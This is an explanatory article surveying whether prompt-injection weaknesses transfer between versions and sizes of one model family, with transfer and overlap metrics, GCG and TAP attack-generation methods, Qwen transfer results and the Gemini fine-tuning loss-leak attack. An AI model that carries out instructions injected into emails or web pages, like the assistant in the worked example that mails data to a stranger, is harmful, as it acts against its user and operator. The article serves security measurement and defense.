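# Shared vulnerabilities to prompt injection across successive versions of a model family

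## Prompt injection, model families and what it means to share a weakness

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model carries them out against the wishes of its user or the company operating the software. Developers have trained their models to resist such attacks for several years, and they replace those models often. Most new models descend in some way from an older one by the same developer. Anyone who builds on them therefore has reason to ask whether attacks that worked on the old version will work on the new one, and whether they will work more often than on a rival developer's model.

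### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, so a conversation has to reach it as a single sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes how a chat template builds this sequence by taking the messages in order and wrapping each one in special tokens that mark its boundaries and role. The traditional roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the software), user, and assistant (the model's own replies). Models that act through tools, called agents, need another role for what the tools return. The program around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, prompts and permissions.

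Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that nothing in the model's architecture keeps these kinds of text apart. Only the markers separate them, and a command inside an email passes through the same computations as a command from the user.

Suppose an office worker, Dana, has an email assistant. The system message describes the job and lists two tools, one for reading mail and one for sending it. Dana asks which of today's messages need an answer. The harness joins the system message and her question into one sequence, and the model continues it with a call to the reading tool. The harness runs the call and appends the text of three emails under the marker for tool output. Two are ordinary. The third is from a stranger and includes a sentence asking any assistant handling the mailbox to reply with the date of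 the office picnic.

The model should now produce a short list for Dana. But its training has also made it likely to do what a request in its input asks, so the next tokens may instead form a call to the sending tool, with the stranger's address and the date of the picnic. The harness receives a well-formed call to a tool the model is permitted to use, and runs it without checking whether Dana or the stranger asked for it. The date of a picnic is of little use to anyone, but an unpaid invoice or a password-reset link would leave the mailbox the same way.

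Programmers have largely solved a comparable problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that input can't be executed as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models can't be protected this way, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions to enforce. On this argument, prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

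Model developers instead train models to prefer instructions from some roles over others. The instruction hierarchy ranks these roles by authority, and a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool, where the developer is the customer who builds an application on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has a longer list. Root rules, which no message can override, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines that context alone can set aside. Under the spec, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

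To teach the ranking, OpenAI writes short conversations in which a higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message tries to get the model to break it. A script checks the reply, and the model is then trained on the results with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), training on conflicts of this kind gave far better resistance than a system message that only spelled out the ranking. Following the ranking is still a learned tendency, and it can fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces successful injections to models inferring a text's role more from its style than from its marker.

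### Injection and jailbreaking

An injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in material the model will fetch while working, as the stranger did with Dana's mailbox. The victim is usually the user, who may never find out. An injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model as its user and overrides the operator's instructions. In a mild example from OpenAI, a developer has set up a math tutor that must not give answers away, and a student asks for just the answer.

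Jailbreaking, by contrast, aims to get a model to produce content that its developer has trained it to withhold, such as malicious code. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularized the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it when they meant jailbreaking and wrote in a title that the two "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the difference in terms of rank. A jailbreak is a user's message overriding the system's safety rules, and a prompt injection is a tool's response overriding the user. The categories can overlap, since a user who imitates a system message to get forbidden content is arguably doing both. Ye and colleagues count that case as injection and exclude jailbreaks that don't involve impersonation.

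The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because much of the research on transferring attacks between models concerns jailbreaks. A model can refuse a request for malicious code by recognizing the topic, whoever is asking. But an injected request to send an email is wrong only because of where it came from, so a model that relies on recognizing dangerous topics can't identify it. Two versions might therefore share a gap in their refusals and still differ in how they treat a command on a web page. Jailbreak studies are useful where injection studies are scarce, but they are weaker evidence about injection than direct tests.

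### Families, versions and what passes between them

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a line of development, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Successive versions are released one after another, as GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.1. Size tiers are larger and smaller models of one generation, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. A dated snapshot is a frozen copy of one version's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. GPT-4o had snapshots from May, August and November 2024, so two studies of "GPT-4o" may have attacked different models.

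A model's name is a poor guide to which earlier models it was built from, because developers seldom publish how they made a release or what they reused. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a partial exception. It documents two models with downloadable weights. They are not named GPT-5 but have much in common with OpenAI's other products.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a large collection, which for gpt-oss contained trillions of tokens. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The high cost is a good reason to build several releases on one pretrained model, and each release then starts from the same weights. A version with its own pretraining run can still reuse parts of earlier models' development. The gpt-oss tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and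 OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training text. The two gpt-oss models also share a tokenizer, training data and later training, though they differ in size, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by teaching it the role markers, the hierarchy, tool use and refusal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used techniques similar to those for its o3 model, and it says the resulting personality is like that of the models in ChatGPT. The message roles also match those of OpenAI's paid models. Other developers use different conventions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists a different set of markers for each of three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the Gemma model's template has no system role. An attack that imitates one developer's markers may therefore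 work better on that developer's next model than on a competitor's.

Policy and methods also carry over from one generation to the next. OpenAI first trained the hierarchy into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, with three levels, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, and the 2026 dataset added a level for developers. In October 2026 the company reorganized its specification around five values, as described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Some inheritance is unplanned. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that modern training text consists largely of conversations already divided into roles, including logs of earlier models at work, in which the assistant nearly always follows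 the system message. A new model trained on such text would pick up the same pattern of trust even without being trained on the hierarchy.

Distillation is a more deliberate form of copying. The developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is often larger. The student learns the teacher's behavior without copying its weights, so a weakness that appears in the teacher's outputs can reappear in the student. If those outputs never involve prompt injection, it is harder to predict whether the student will share the teacher's vulnerability to it.

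Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, makes a new version less likely to inherit the last one's weaknesses. If the new version is trained on the attacks that beat the last one, those exact texts will probably stop working, but new attacks that use the same trick may still work.

A single round of training can make closely related models differ in one weakness while they still share another. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on its hierarchy tasks and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. On TensorTrust, a benchmark of prompt attacks, the score for keeping to the developer's instructions against a hostile user rose from 0.76 to 0.91 after the training. On OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and developer messages, the score stayed at 0.86.

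### Same string, same class, similar rate

Two models may share a weakness in the sense that one exact text, called an attack string, works on both. For example, Dana's employer moves the email assistant to a newer version, the stranger resends the same message, and the assistant sends out the picnic date again.

Sharing a weakness may also mean that an attack class works on both versions. A class is the general trick that many strings have in common, such as posing as an administrator. The old string might fail on the new version while a reworded one with the same pose succeeds. Evidence that a string carries over is also evidence that its class does, at least in that instance, but a class can carry over even when a particular string does not. A developer can therefore truthfully report that every known attack string has stopped working even though the same trick still works when reworded.

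In the loosest sense, two models share a weakness if they have similar attack success rates, meaning that about the same share of attempts achieves the attacker's goal. Similar rates are weak evidence of a common weakness, because two models could each fall to ten attacks in a hundred with none of the ten in common. Likewise, GPT-5 Mini and its retrained copy both scored 0.86, but the scores don't show whether they failed in the same conversations.

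It matters in practice whether models share a weakness to specific attack strings or to a whole class of attacks. An operator can replay an archive of old attacks on a new release in an afternoon, but if they all fail, that is reassuring only about those strings. Claims about classes are more useful but harder to make precise, because they depend on how broadly the class is defined. For example, "text that pretends to authority" covers so many attacks that almost any model, from any developer, will be vulnerable to at least one. A shared weakness to a class is evidence about a family only if unrelated models that are equally robust in general resist that class better.

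*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a large public contest in attacking AI agents, makes the best-known claim that model families share weaknesses. It says that models from one family or provider "exhibit similar vulnerability patterns" and names two pairs: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The organizers tested attack strings made for one model on the others, but their conclusion, hedged with "may", is about common classes of injection. The two pairs also differ, since the Sonnets are successive versions in one tier, while GPT-4.5 is, according to the report, an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o. Some of the contest's goals were to produce forbidden content, so part of the evidence is about jailbreaking.

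In the same data, attacks that worked on the robust models tended to work on many others, and the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. Either tendency could also explain a high success rate between two related models, even if they share no special weakness.

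## How a shared weakness is measured

A few simple measures help separate a shared weakness from the effects of strong attacks and weak targets. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attack strings for email assistants like Dana's and runs each one once on version 1 of a model and once on version 2. The tester finds that 100 attacks succeed on version 1 and 80 succeed on version 2, with 50 succeeding on both. That leaves 50 that work only on version 1, 30 only on version 2, and 870 on neither.

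### Success rates and transfer rates

The attack success rate is the most common measure:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The attack success rate is 10% for version 1 and 8% for version 2. This rate can change a great deal depending on which attempts are counted in the denominator. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them to be judged and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%, while dividing by the judged attempts would give 12.8%.

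The transfer rate looks only at attacks that beat a source model, and asks how many also beat a target model without any changes:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both A and B ÷ attacks that succeed on A

Of the 100 attacks that succeed against version 1, 50 also succeed against version 2, so the transfer rate from version 1 to version 2 is 50%. In the other direction it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, so a transfer rate means little unless its direction is given. The rate from version 1 to version 2 could not have been higher than 80%, because only 80 attacks succeed against version 2.

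When researchers compare more than two models, they usually put these rates in a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. The diagonal holds the results of rerunning attacks on the model they originally worked against.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Two models with nothing in common would still fall to some of the same attacks. If success on one were independent of success on the other, the expected overlap would be:

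chance overlap = number of attacks × success rate on A × success rate on B

In the example, the overlap expected by chance is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 8 attacks. That would give a transfer rate of 8%, the same as the attack success rate against version 2. The actual overlap is 50 attacks, more than six times as large.

The phi correlation puts the overlap on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that both models fall to exactly the same attacks. It uses all four groups of attacks:

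phi = (both × neither − only A × only B) ÷ √(A succeeds × A fails × B succeeds × B fails)

For the two versions, this is (50 × 870 − 50 × 30) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920), or about 0.52. Because the two totals differ, phi could not have exceeded 0.88.

A related measure, error consistency, starts from how often two models agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why raw agreement is misleading: two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Error consistency subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the most that could have remained:

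error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two versions agree on 920 attacks out of 1,000, but chance would already give 836. Error consistency is therefore 0.51, close to phi.

Overlap can easily exceed chance, however, because the formula for chance overlap assumes that all attacks are equally strong. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, ran the same 630 injections on agents built on six models. Of these injections, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 128 against Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 72 against both. Chance would have given an overlap of about 16. The phi correlation is 0.66, higher than for the two versions in the example, even though these models come from different developers.

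Part of the reason is that some injections worked much better than others. Some asked the agent to click a button and others a link, and buttons accounted for 77 of the successes on GPT-5 and 113 of those on Claude. If half of the injections used buttons, calculating the overlap expected by chance separately for buttons and links raises it from 16 to about 28. Other differences in strength presumably explain some of the remaining overlap. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found something similar when it ranked forbidden requests by how many tries each one took. The rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

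Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address the same problem in tests of knowledge and reasoning. Nearly all models are prone to certain wrong answers. For each pair of models, they therefore use all the other models in the study to estimate how often two models that both get a given question wrong will pick the same answer. They count only agreement above that level as a link between the pair. A tester could do the same with attacks by estimating each attack's strength from models outside the pair.

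### Within-family excess

A simpler approach is to compare version 2 with an unrelated model. The within-family excess is:

within-family excess = transfer rate to a related model − transfer rate to an equally robust unrelated model

Suppose 80 of the 1,000 attacks also succeed against a rival developer's model, but only 30 of them are among the 100 that succeeded against version 1. The transfer rate to the rival is 30%, so the within-family excess is 20 percentage points. Chance alone would again produce 8 shared attacks. The other 22 are best explained by strong attacks or by weaknesses shared by models from different developers.

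The comparison fails if the unrelated model is much weaker or stronger than version 2. For example, 600 of the 1,000 attacks might succeed, more or less at random, against a poorly defended model. About 60 of the 100 attacks that worked on version 1 would then work on this model too. Its transfer rate would be higher than version 2's, even though it shares no particular weakness with version 1.

| Target | Attacks that succeed | Shared with version 1 | Chance overlap | Transfer rate from version 1 | Phi |
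|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 80 | 50 | 8 | 50% | 0.52 |
| Rival model | 80 | 30 | 8 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Poorly defended model | 600 | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0 |

An unusually robust comparison model causes the opposite error. Almost no attacks will transfer to it, so any relative of the source model will look vulnerable by comparison. Hofer and colleagues compared transfer within the Qwen family with transfer to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may be harder to attack in general.

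Relying on one rival is also risky. If a second, equally robust rival shared 40 attacks with version 1, the excess measured against it would be only 10 points. Averaging over several unrelated models is safer.

### What an update fixes and what it breaks

In the example, the success rate drops by only two points between versions, although the results of 80 attacks change. The update blocks 50 attacks that used to succeed and lets through 30 that used to fail.

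In machine learning, a negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips. If resisting an attack counts as correct, the rate here is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the items that the old model got right, which would give 30 ÷ 900, or 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new model's errors, which for version 2 gives 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. This last figure is probably the most useful for someone who has only an archive of attacks that worked on the old model, because it is the share of version 2's known weaknesses that the archive would miss.

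*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar idea in security research, the "robustness negative flip", in which an attacker can find a small change to an input that fools the updated classifier but none that fools the old one.

Sheng and Lu studied negative flips, which are cases that an old model gets right and its update gets wrong. They used questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and five updates within open-weight model families. The old model's low confidence explained only part of the negative flips, and explained less as the tasks got harder. Testers would therefore miss some new failures if they watched only the cases that the old model barely got right. If attacks behave in the same way, those that nearly succeeded against version 1 will only partly predict which ones succeed against version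 2.

### Reruns set a ceiling

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an attack can succeed once and fail the next time on the same model. Suppose a tester takes 100 attacks that succeeded on version 1, reruns them on version 1, and only 70 succeed again. An exact copy of version 1 would then have an expected transfer rate of about 70%, so that is the practical ceiling for a successor that is no weaker than the original.

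An unchanged model would have had a transfer rate of 70%, so the 50% transfer to version 2 is 71% of the ceiling. Of the 50 attacks that the update seemed to fix, about 30 might have failed anyway. The within-family excess is still 20 points, which puts version 2 halfway between the unrelated rival, at 30%, and an unchanged model.

The apparent new weaknesses are also doubtful. If the tester reran all 1,000 attacks on version 1 and again saw 100 successes, 70 would be attacks that had succeeded the first time and 30 would be attacks that had failed. An unchanged model would therefore show 30 "new" weaknesses, as many as version 2 did, so these results are not good evidence that the update introduced any.

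This much noise is realistic. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, and many failed. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, so luck could still have played a large part. Results for individual injections could also be noisy even when the overall success rate is steady. When Korgul and colleagues repeated 120 of their tests three times, the overall rate moved by less than three percentage points, but the injections that succeeded could have differed from one run to the next.

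Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how badly single runs can mislead in comparisons of model versions. He gave the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to both versions in two pairs. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but answers reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably got worse on 254. For Llama 3 and 3.1, he also compared the repeated runs with single ones. In the single runs, 329 questions changed between right and wrong, but 83 of those changes were within the range of noise. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model's behavior had reliably changed. These are small models answering exam questions, so the exact proportions may not carry over to attacks, but the remedy of running every attack several times on every model, including the source, still applies.

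### How the choice of attacks distorts the result

The example assumed that the tester had the same 1,000 attacks for every model from the start. Most real collections come from people trying to break particular models and copying what works. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied this copying in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model to guard an account and try to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack made on them. Within a week, they had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their own defense, versus 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but had never been used on them.

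An attacker who has beaten version 1 will tend to try the same text on version 2 and edit it until it works. The edited text is recorded as a success against version 2, and it probably still works on version 1. Some of the measured overlap therefore comes from the attacker's search rather than from the models. This bias would inflate overlap most within families if attackers expected related models to share weaknesses and tried old successes on them first. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the models under random false names, which made it harder to guess which were related. Participants could still adapt a success from one model to another, and the organizers acknowledge that this may have inflated transfer.

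Building a benchmark out of successful attacks creates a second bias. If the tester keeps only the 100 attacks that beat version 1 and runs them again, they succeed 70% of the time against version 1 and 50% of the time against version 2. Version 2 appears 20 points safer, although the gap over all 1,000 attacks was two points. The benchmark omits the 30 attacks that beat only version 2. Any model that nobody attacked while the benchmark was being built has the same advantage. Dziemian and colleagues, for instance, added Gemini 3 Pro only at the rerun stage, so their benchmark had attacks selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro but none for beating its successor. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in one case, attacks developed specifically for an upgraded Claude model succeeded far more often than the old ones.

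Models related to the attacked model benefit less from this bias than unrelated models do. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes experiments with 18 pretrained models, in which the experimenters kept only test questions that were hard for one chosen model. The filtered tests disproportionately lowered the scores of other models built on the same pretrained model, and the ranking of models changed depending on which model was chosen. These results are some evidence of inherited weaknesses and a reason not to rank developers using attacks found mainly on one developer's models.

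The number of tries matters as well. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

success within K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticize a well-known comparison of two jailbreaking methods. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on one attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

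Allowing more tries per attack also inflates the transfer rate. Suppose every attack in the example had a 10% chance of beating version 1 and an 8% chance of beating version 2 on each try. With ten tries, about 65% of the attacks would beat version 1 and 57% would beat version 2. The overlap expected by chance would grow from 8 attacks to about 368, and the transfer rate would be 57% without any shared weakness. This calculation can overstate the growth because in practice some attacks and settings are much harder than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, they would have passed 99% by the 25th.

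Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can also make successive versions falsely appear to share a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues show that using a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems could produce measured success rates of 60% and 46% when the true rate for both is 50%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. They also cite a case in which automated judges often misclassified a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful. If successive versions share a style of reply that the judge misclassifies in this way, they will seem to fail on the same attacks. The risk is smaller where software can check whether the agent made a specific tool call or clicked a specific link.

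### A study that could isolate a family effect

A convincing study would need several families with at least three successive versions in each, and models from different developers that are similar in age and robustness. The same attackers would spend equal time and an equal number of tries on each model, without knowing its name. The researchers would then run every attack on every model several times, using the same harness and the same test of success. They would include the attacks that failed on their original target, because they need those to calculate how much overlap to expect by chance.

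They could analyze the results with a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds of success, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), as a sum of separate influences:

log-odds of success = baseline + attack strength + target vulnerability + same-family term + same-model term

Attack strength is high for attacks that work on many models, and target vulnerability is high for models that many attacks work on. The same-family term applies only when the target is related to the model the attacker used to develop the attack. The same-model term applies when the target is that model, so that the advantage of a tailor-made attack is not counted as a family effect. In the invented example, version 2 and the rival are equally robust, but the transfer rates are 50% and 30%. A same-family term of about 0.85 would account for the difference, which means that being in the same family multiplies the odds of success by 2.3.

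Researchers already use most of these methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a logistic model to 20,812 attacks and responses, with separate terms for the attack template and the target model. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a similar analysis in which the variance between prompts (3.67) was far larger than the variance between the people involved (0.43). An analysis that left out attack strength would therefore miss much of the variation. The family term is usually missing. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that most methods for more efficient safety testing either evaluate models one at a time, as if they were unrelated, or need access to their internals.

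Research on ordinary mistakes offers a good precedent for the family term. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. With accuracy and other characteristics held fixed, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, regardless of developer, so a study of attacks would also have to allow for the possibility that robust models resemble each other across families.

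The number of families limits how much such a study can establish. Four families with three versions each would yield 12 pairs of related models and 54 pairs of unrelated ones, but many of the pairs share a model, so they are not independent evidence. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs made from 38 models and estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole models instead of pairs. For a claim about families in general, it makes sense to count each family as one observation, which would leave only four.

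Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closest to this design. They ran the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and collected ten replies per prompt from each model. They measured an attack's strength by the average score of the ten replies and its success by the highest score. An attack's strength on the source model and the similarity of the two models' internal representations both helped predict transfer. But they measured similarity directly and did not estimate the effect of belonging to the same family. The Qwen models were also six sizes of a single version, so only Llama and Gemma allowed comparison between successive releases.

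## Controlled experiments that move attacks between related models

In controlled transfer experiments, researchers choose the models and keep the tasks, harness and success test constant, which avoids several of the biases in attacks collected from the public. Most of these experiments still lack part of the ideal design. Some compare related models with unrelated ones but include no successors, and others include successors but no unrelated models.

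### How software writes an injection

Researchers usually generate the attacks automatically. Hofer and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), two methods from jailbreak research.

GCG searches for tokens that make a chosen reply more likely. The attacker writes the malicious request in plain words, puts filler tokens around it, and picks a reply that would show the model going along with it. For Dana's email assistant, this could be a sentence announcing that it will send the date of the picnic. A program then calculates the loss:

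loss = −log(probability that the model gives the chosen reply)

The loss is low when the reply is likely. The program also calculates a gradient, which estimates how replacing each filler token with a different one would change the loss. It uses these estimates to list promising replacements, tries them on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG works directly only on open-weight models.

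Hofer and colleagues put 15 filler tokens before the attacker's request and 15 after it, and tried 256 replacements at each of 800 steps. The result is a readable request surrounded by gibberish. They optimized the filler to make the model produce a sentence of agreement instead of the exact tool call, because a tool call is long and one wrong character breaks it. They also made universal strings, meant to work in many situations, by minimizing the average loss over 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's request.

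TAP needs only the target's replies. One language model writes several injections, the target processes them, and another model scores each reply from 1 to 10 for how far the target complied. The program discards the weakest injections and returns the best ones, with their scores and the target's replies, to the first model, which writes variations of them. Hofer and colleagues began with three injections, made three variations of each injection that remained, kept at most eight at a time, and ran up to five rounds. TAP's injections are ordinary readable text, such as a fake notice from an administrator.

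They tested both methods on 80 pairs of tasks and malicious requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces in which software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, TAP succeeded in about 45% of runs and GCG in about 24%. The gradient seems to have contributed little. In two of the benchmark's four settings, a variant of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random did at least as well as standard GCG, with a success rate of about 33% compared with 25%. The strings still fit the source model closely, because both variants keep only replacements that lower the loss on that model.

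### From a small model to its larger siblings

Hofer and colleagues then ran GCG strings made on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 of the 80 pairs, kept only strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, and ran each string six times on each target. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Target | Relation to Qwen3-4B | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
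|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Larger sibling | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Larger sibling | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Larger sibling that reasons at length | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unrelated | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unrelated | Below 2% | Below 2% |

On Qwen3-32B, universal strings reached 76% of the ceiling set by the source's own rate, and single-task strings reached 40%. If Hofer and colleagues used the same runs to choose the strings and calculate the source's rate, the ceiling is somewhat too high and the true shares are larger. Either way, many of the same strings worked on models with eight and almost sixty times as many parameters as the source, without being adjusted for them.

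Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier to transfer is "family-specific rather than purely scale-dependent". The comparison with GPT-5 and Claude is poor evidence for this, because those models resist almost all attacks. Even the TAP attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on GPT-5 itself succeeded in under 5% of runs. A string made for another model by a weaker method was very unlikely to succeed more often, whether or not that model was related to GPT-5.

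Testing the strings on Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight Google model already attacked in the same study, would have given a much fairer comparison. It is unrelated to Qwen and the same size as the source model, though it was worse at using tools. The transfer test also lacked a run of the request without the filler tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time in the Slack setting and 20% in the banking setting. If the larger Qwen models follow plain instructions as readily, some of their apparent susceptibility to the strings has nothing to do with the filler.

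Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful of the unrelated targets, because Gemini models of its generation are fairly easy to attack. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that its larger sibling, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the most vulnerable of nine models. If Flash is generally about as vulnerable as the larger Qwen models, the within-family excess for the two standard siblings is 22 to 28 percentage points. That would be a large family effect, but the experiment didn't test whether Flash and the larger Qwen models are similarly robust.

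The weakness of the source model is another possible explanation. In the web-agent tests by Korgul and colleagues, injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other agents 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that break a strong model mostly break weaker ones too, whoever developed them, but the reverse doesn't hold. Qwen3-4B was the most vulnerable model that Hofer and colleagues attacked, so strings optimized on it would probably have done badly on GPT-5 even if families didn't matter. The two studies also used different types of text. Korgul and colleagues wrote readable appeals, which may depend less on the details of one model than GCG's gibberish does. Hofer and colleagues didn't try their readable TAP injections on other models, so their results don't show whether readable text transfers better.

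Some other optimized prompts transfer poorly even between related models. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers to waste the provider's computing power. An automated search also fits these prompts to a source model, though they are not injections. Prompts made on a version of Llama fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 data lost much of their effect on other Llama variants but stayed effective on models fine-tuned on the same data. A shared name or base model therefore doesn't guarantee that strings will transfer, and the Qwen result may depend on how much training the Qwen models shared.

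The related Qwen models were also all different sizes of the same generation. The experiment is therefore evidence about an attacker who practices on a small free model before attacking a larger one from that generation, but it offers little evidence about whether attacks still work after a customer replaces last year's model with this year's.

### Across three generations of Gemini

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on successor models in *Fun-tuning*. Google doesn't release the weights of its Gemini models, so an attacker can't calculate gradients for them. But it did offer a fine-tuning service that trained a model further on a customer's examples and reported the loss for each one. Labunets and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much the training changes the model, so close to zero that the model barely changed. The reported loss then indicated how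 close Gemini was to giving the reply they wanted.

The service returned the losses in shuffled order, but it used the same shuffle every time for a given number of examples. Labunets and colleagues could recover most of the order by submitting increasingly garbled copies of a known reply, since the loss should rise with the garbling. They could then score 1,000 replacement tokens in one job. Google restricted the relevant settings in April 2025, after the researchers reported the problem.

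The attacks were built from 40 indirect injections in PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta, with 20 adjustable tokens on each side of the malicious instruction. Attacking one example took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The injections were meant to make the model give a false answer or send the user to a phishing site, and involved no tool calls. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as a failure if the reply alerted the user to it.

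The two controls were the original injection without any added tokens and a random search, which ran the same procedure but replaced the losses with random numbers. The table gives success rates at the models' default settings, with the difference between fun-tuning and random search in the last column.

| Attacks made on | Tested on | Original injections | Random search | Fun-tuning | Gain over random search |
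|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Same model | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
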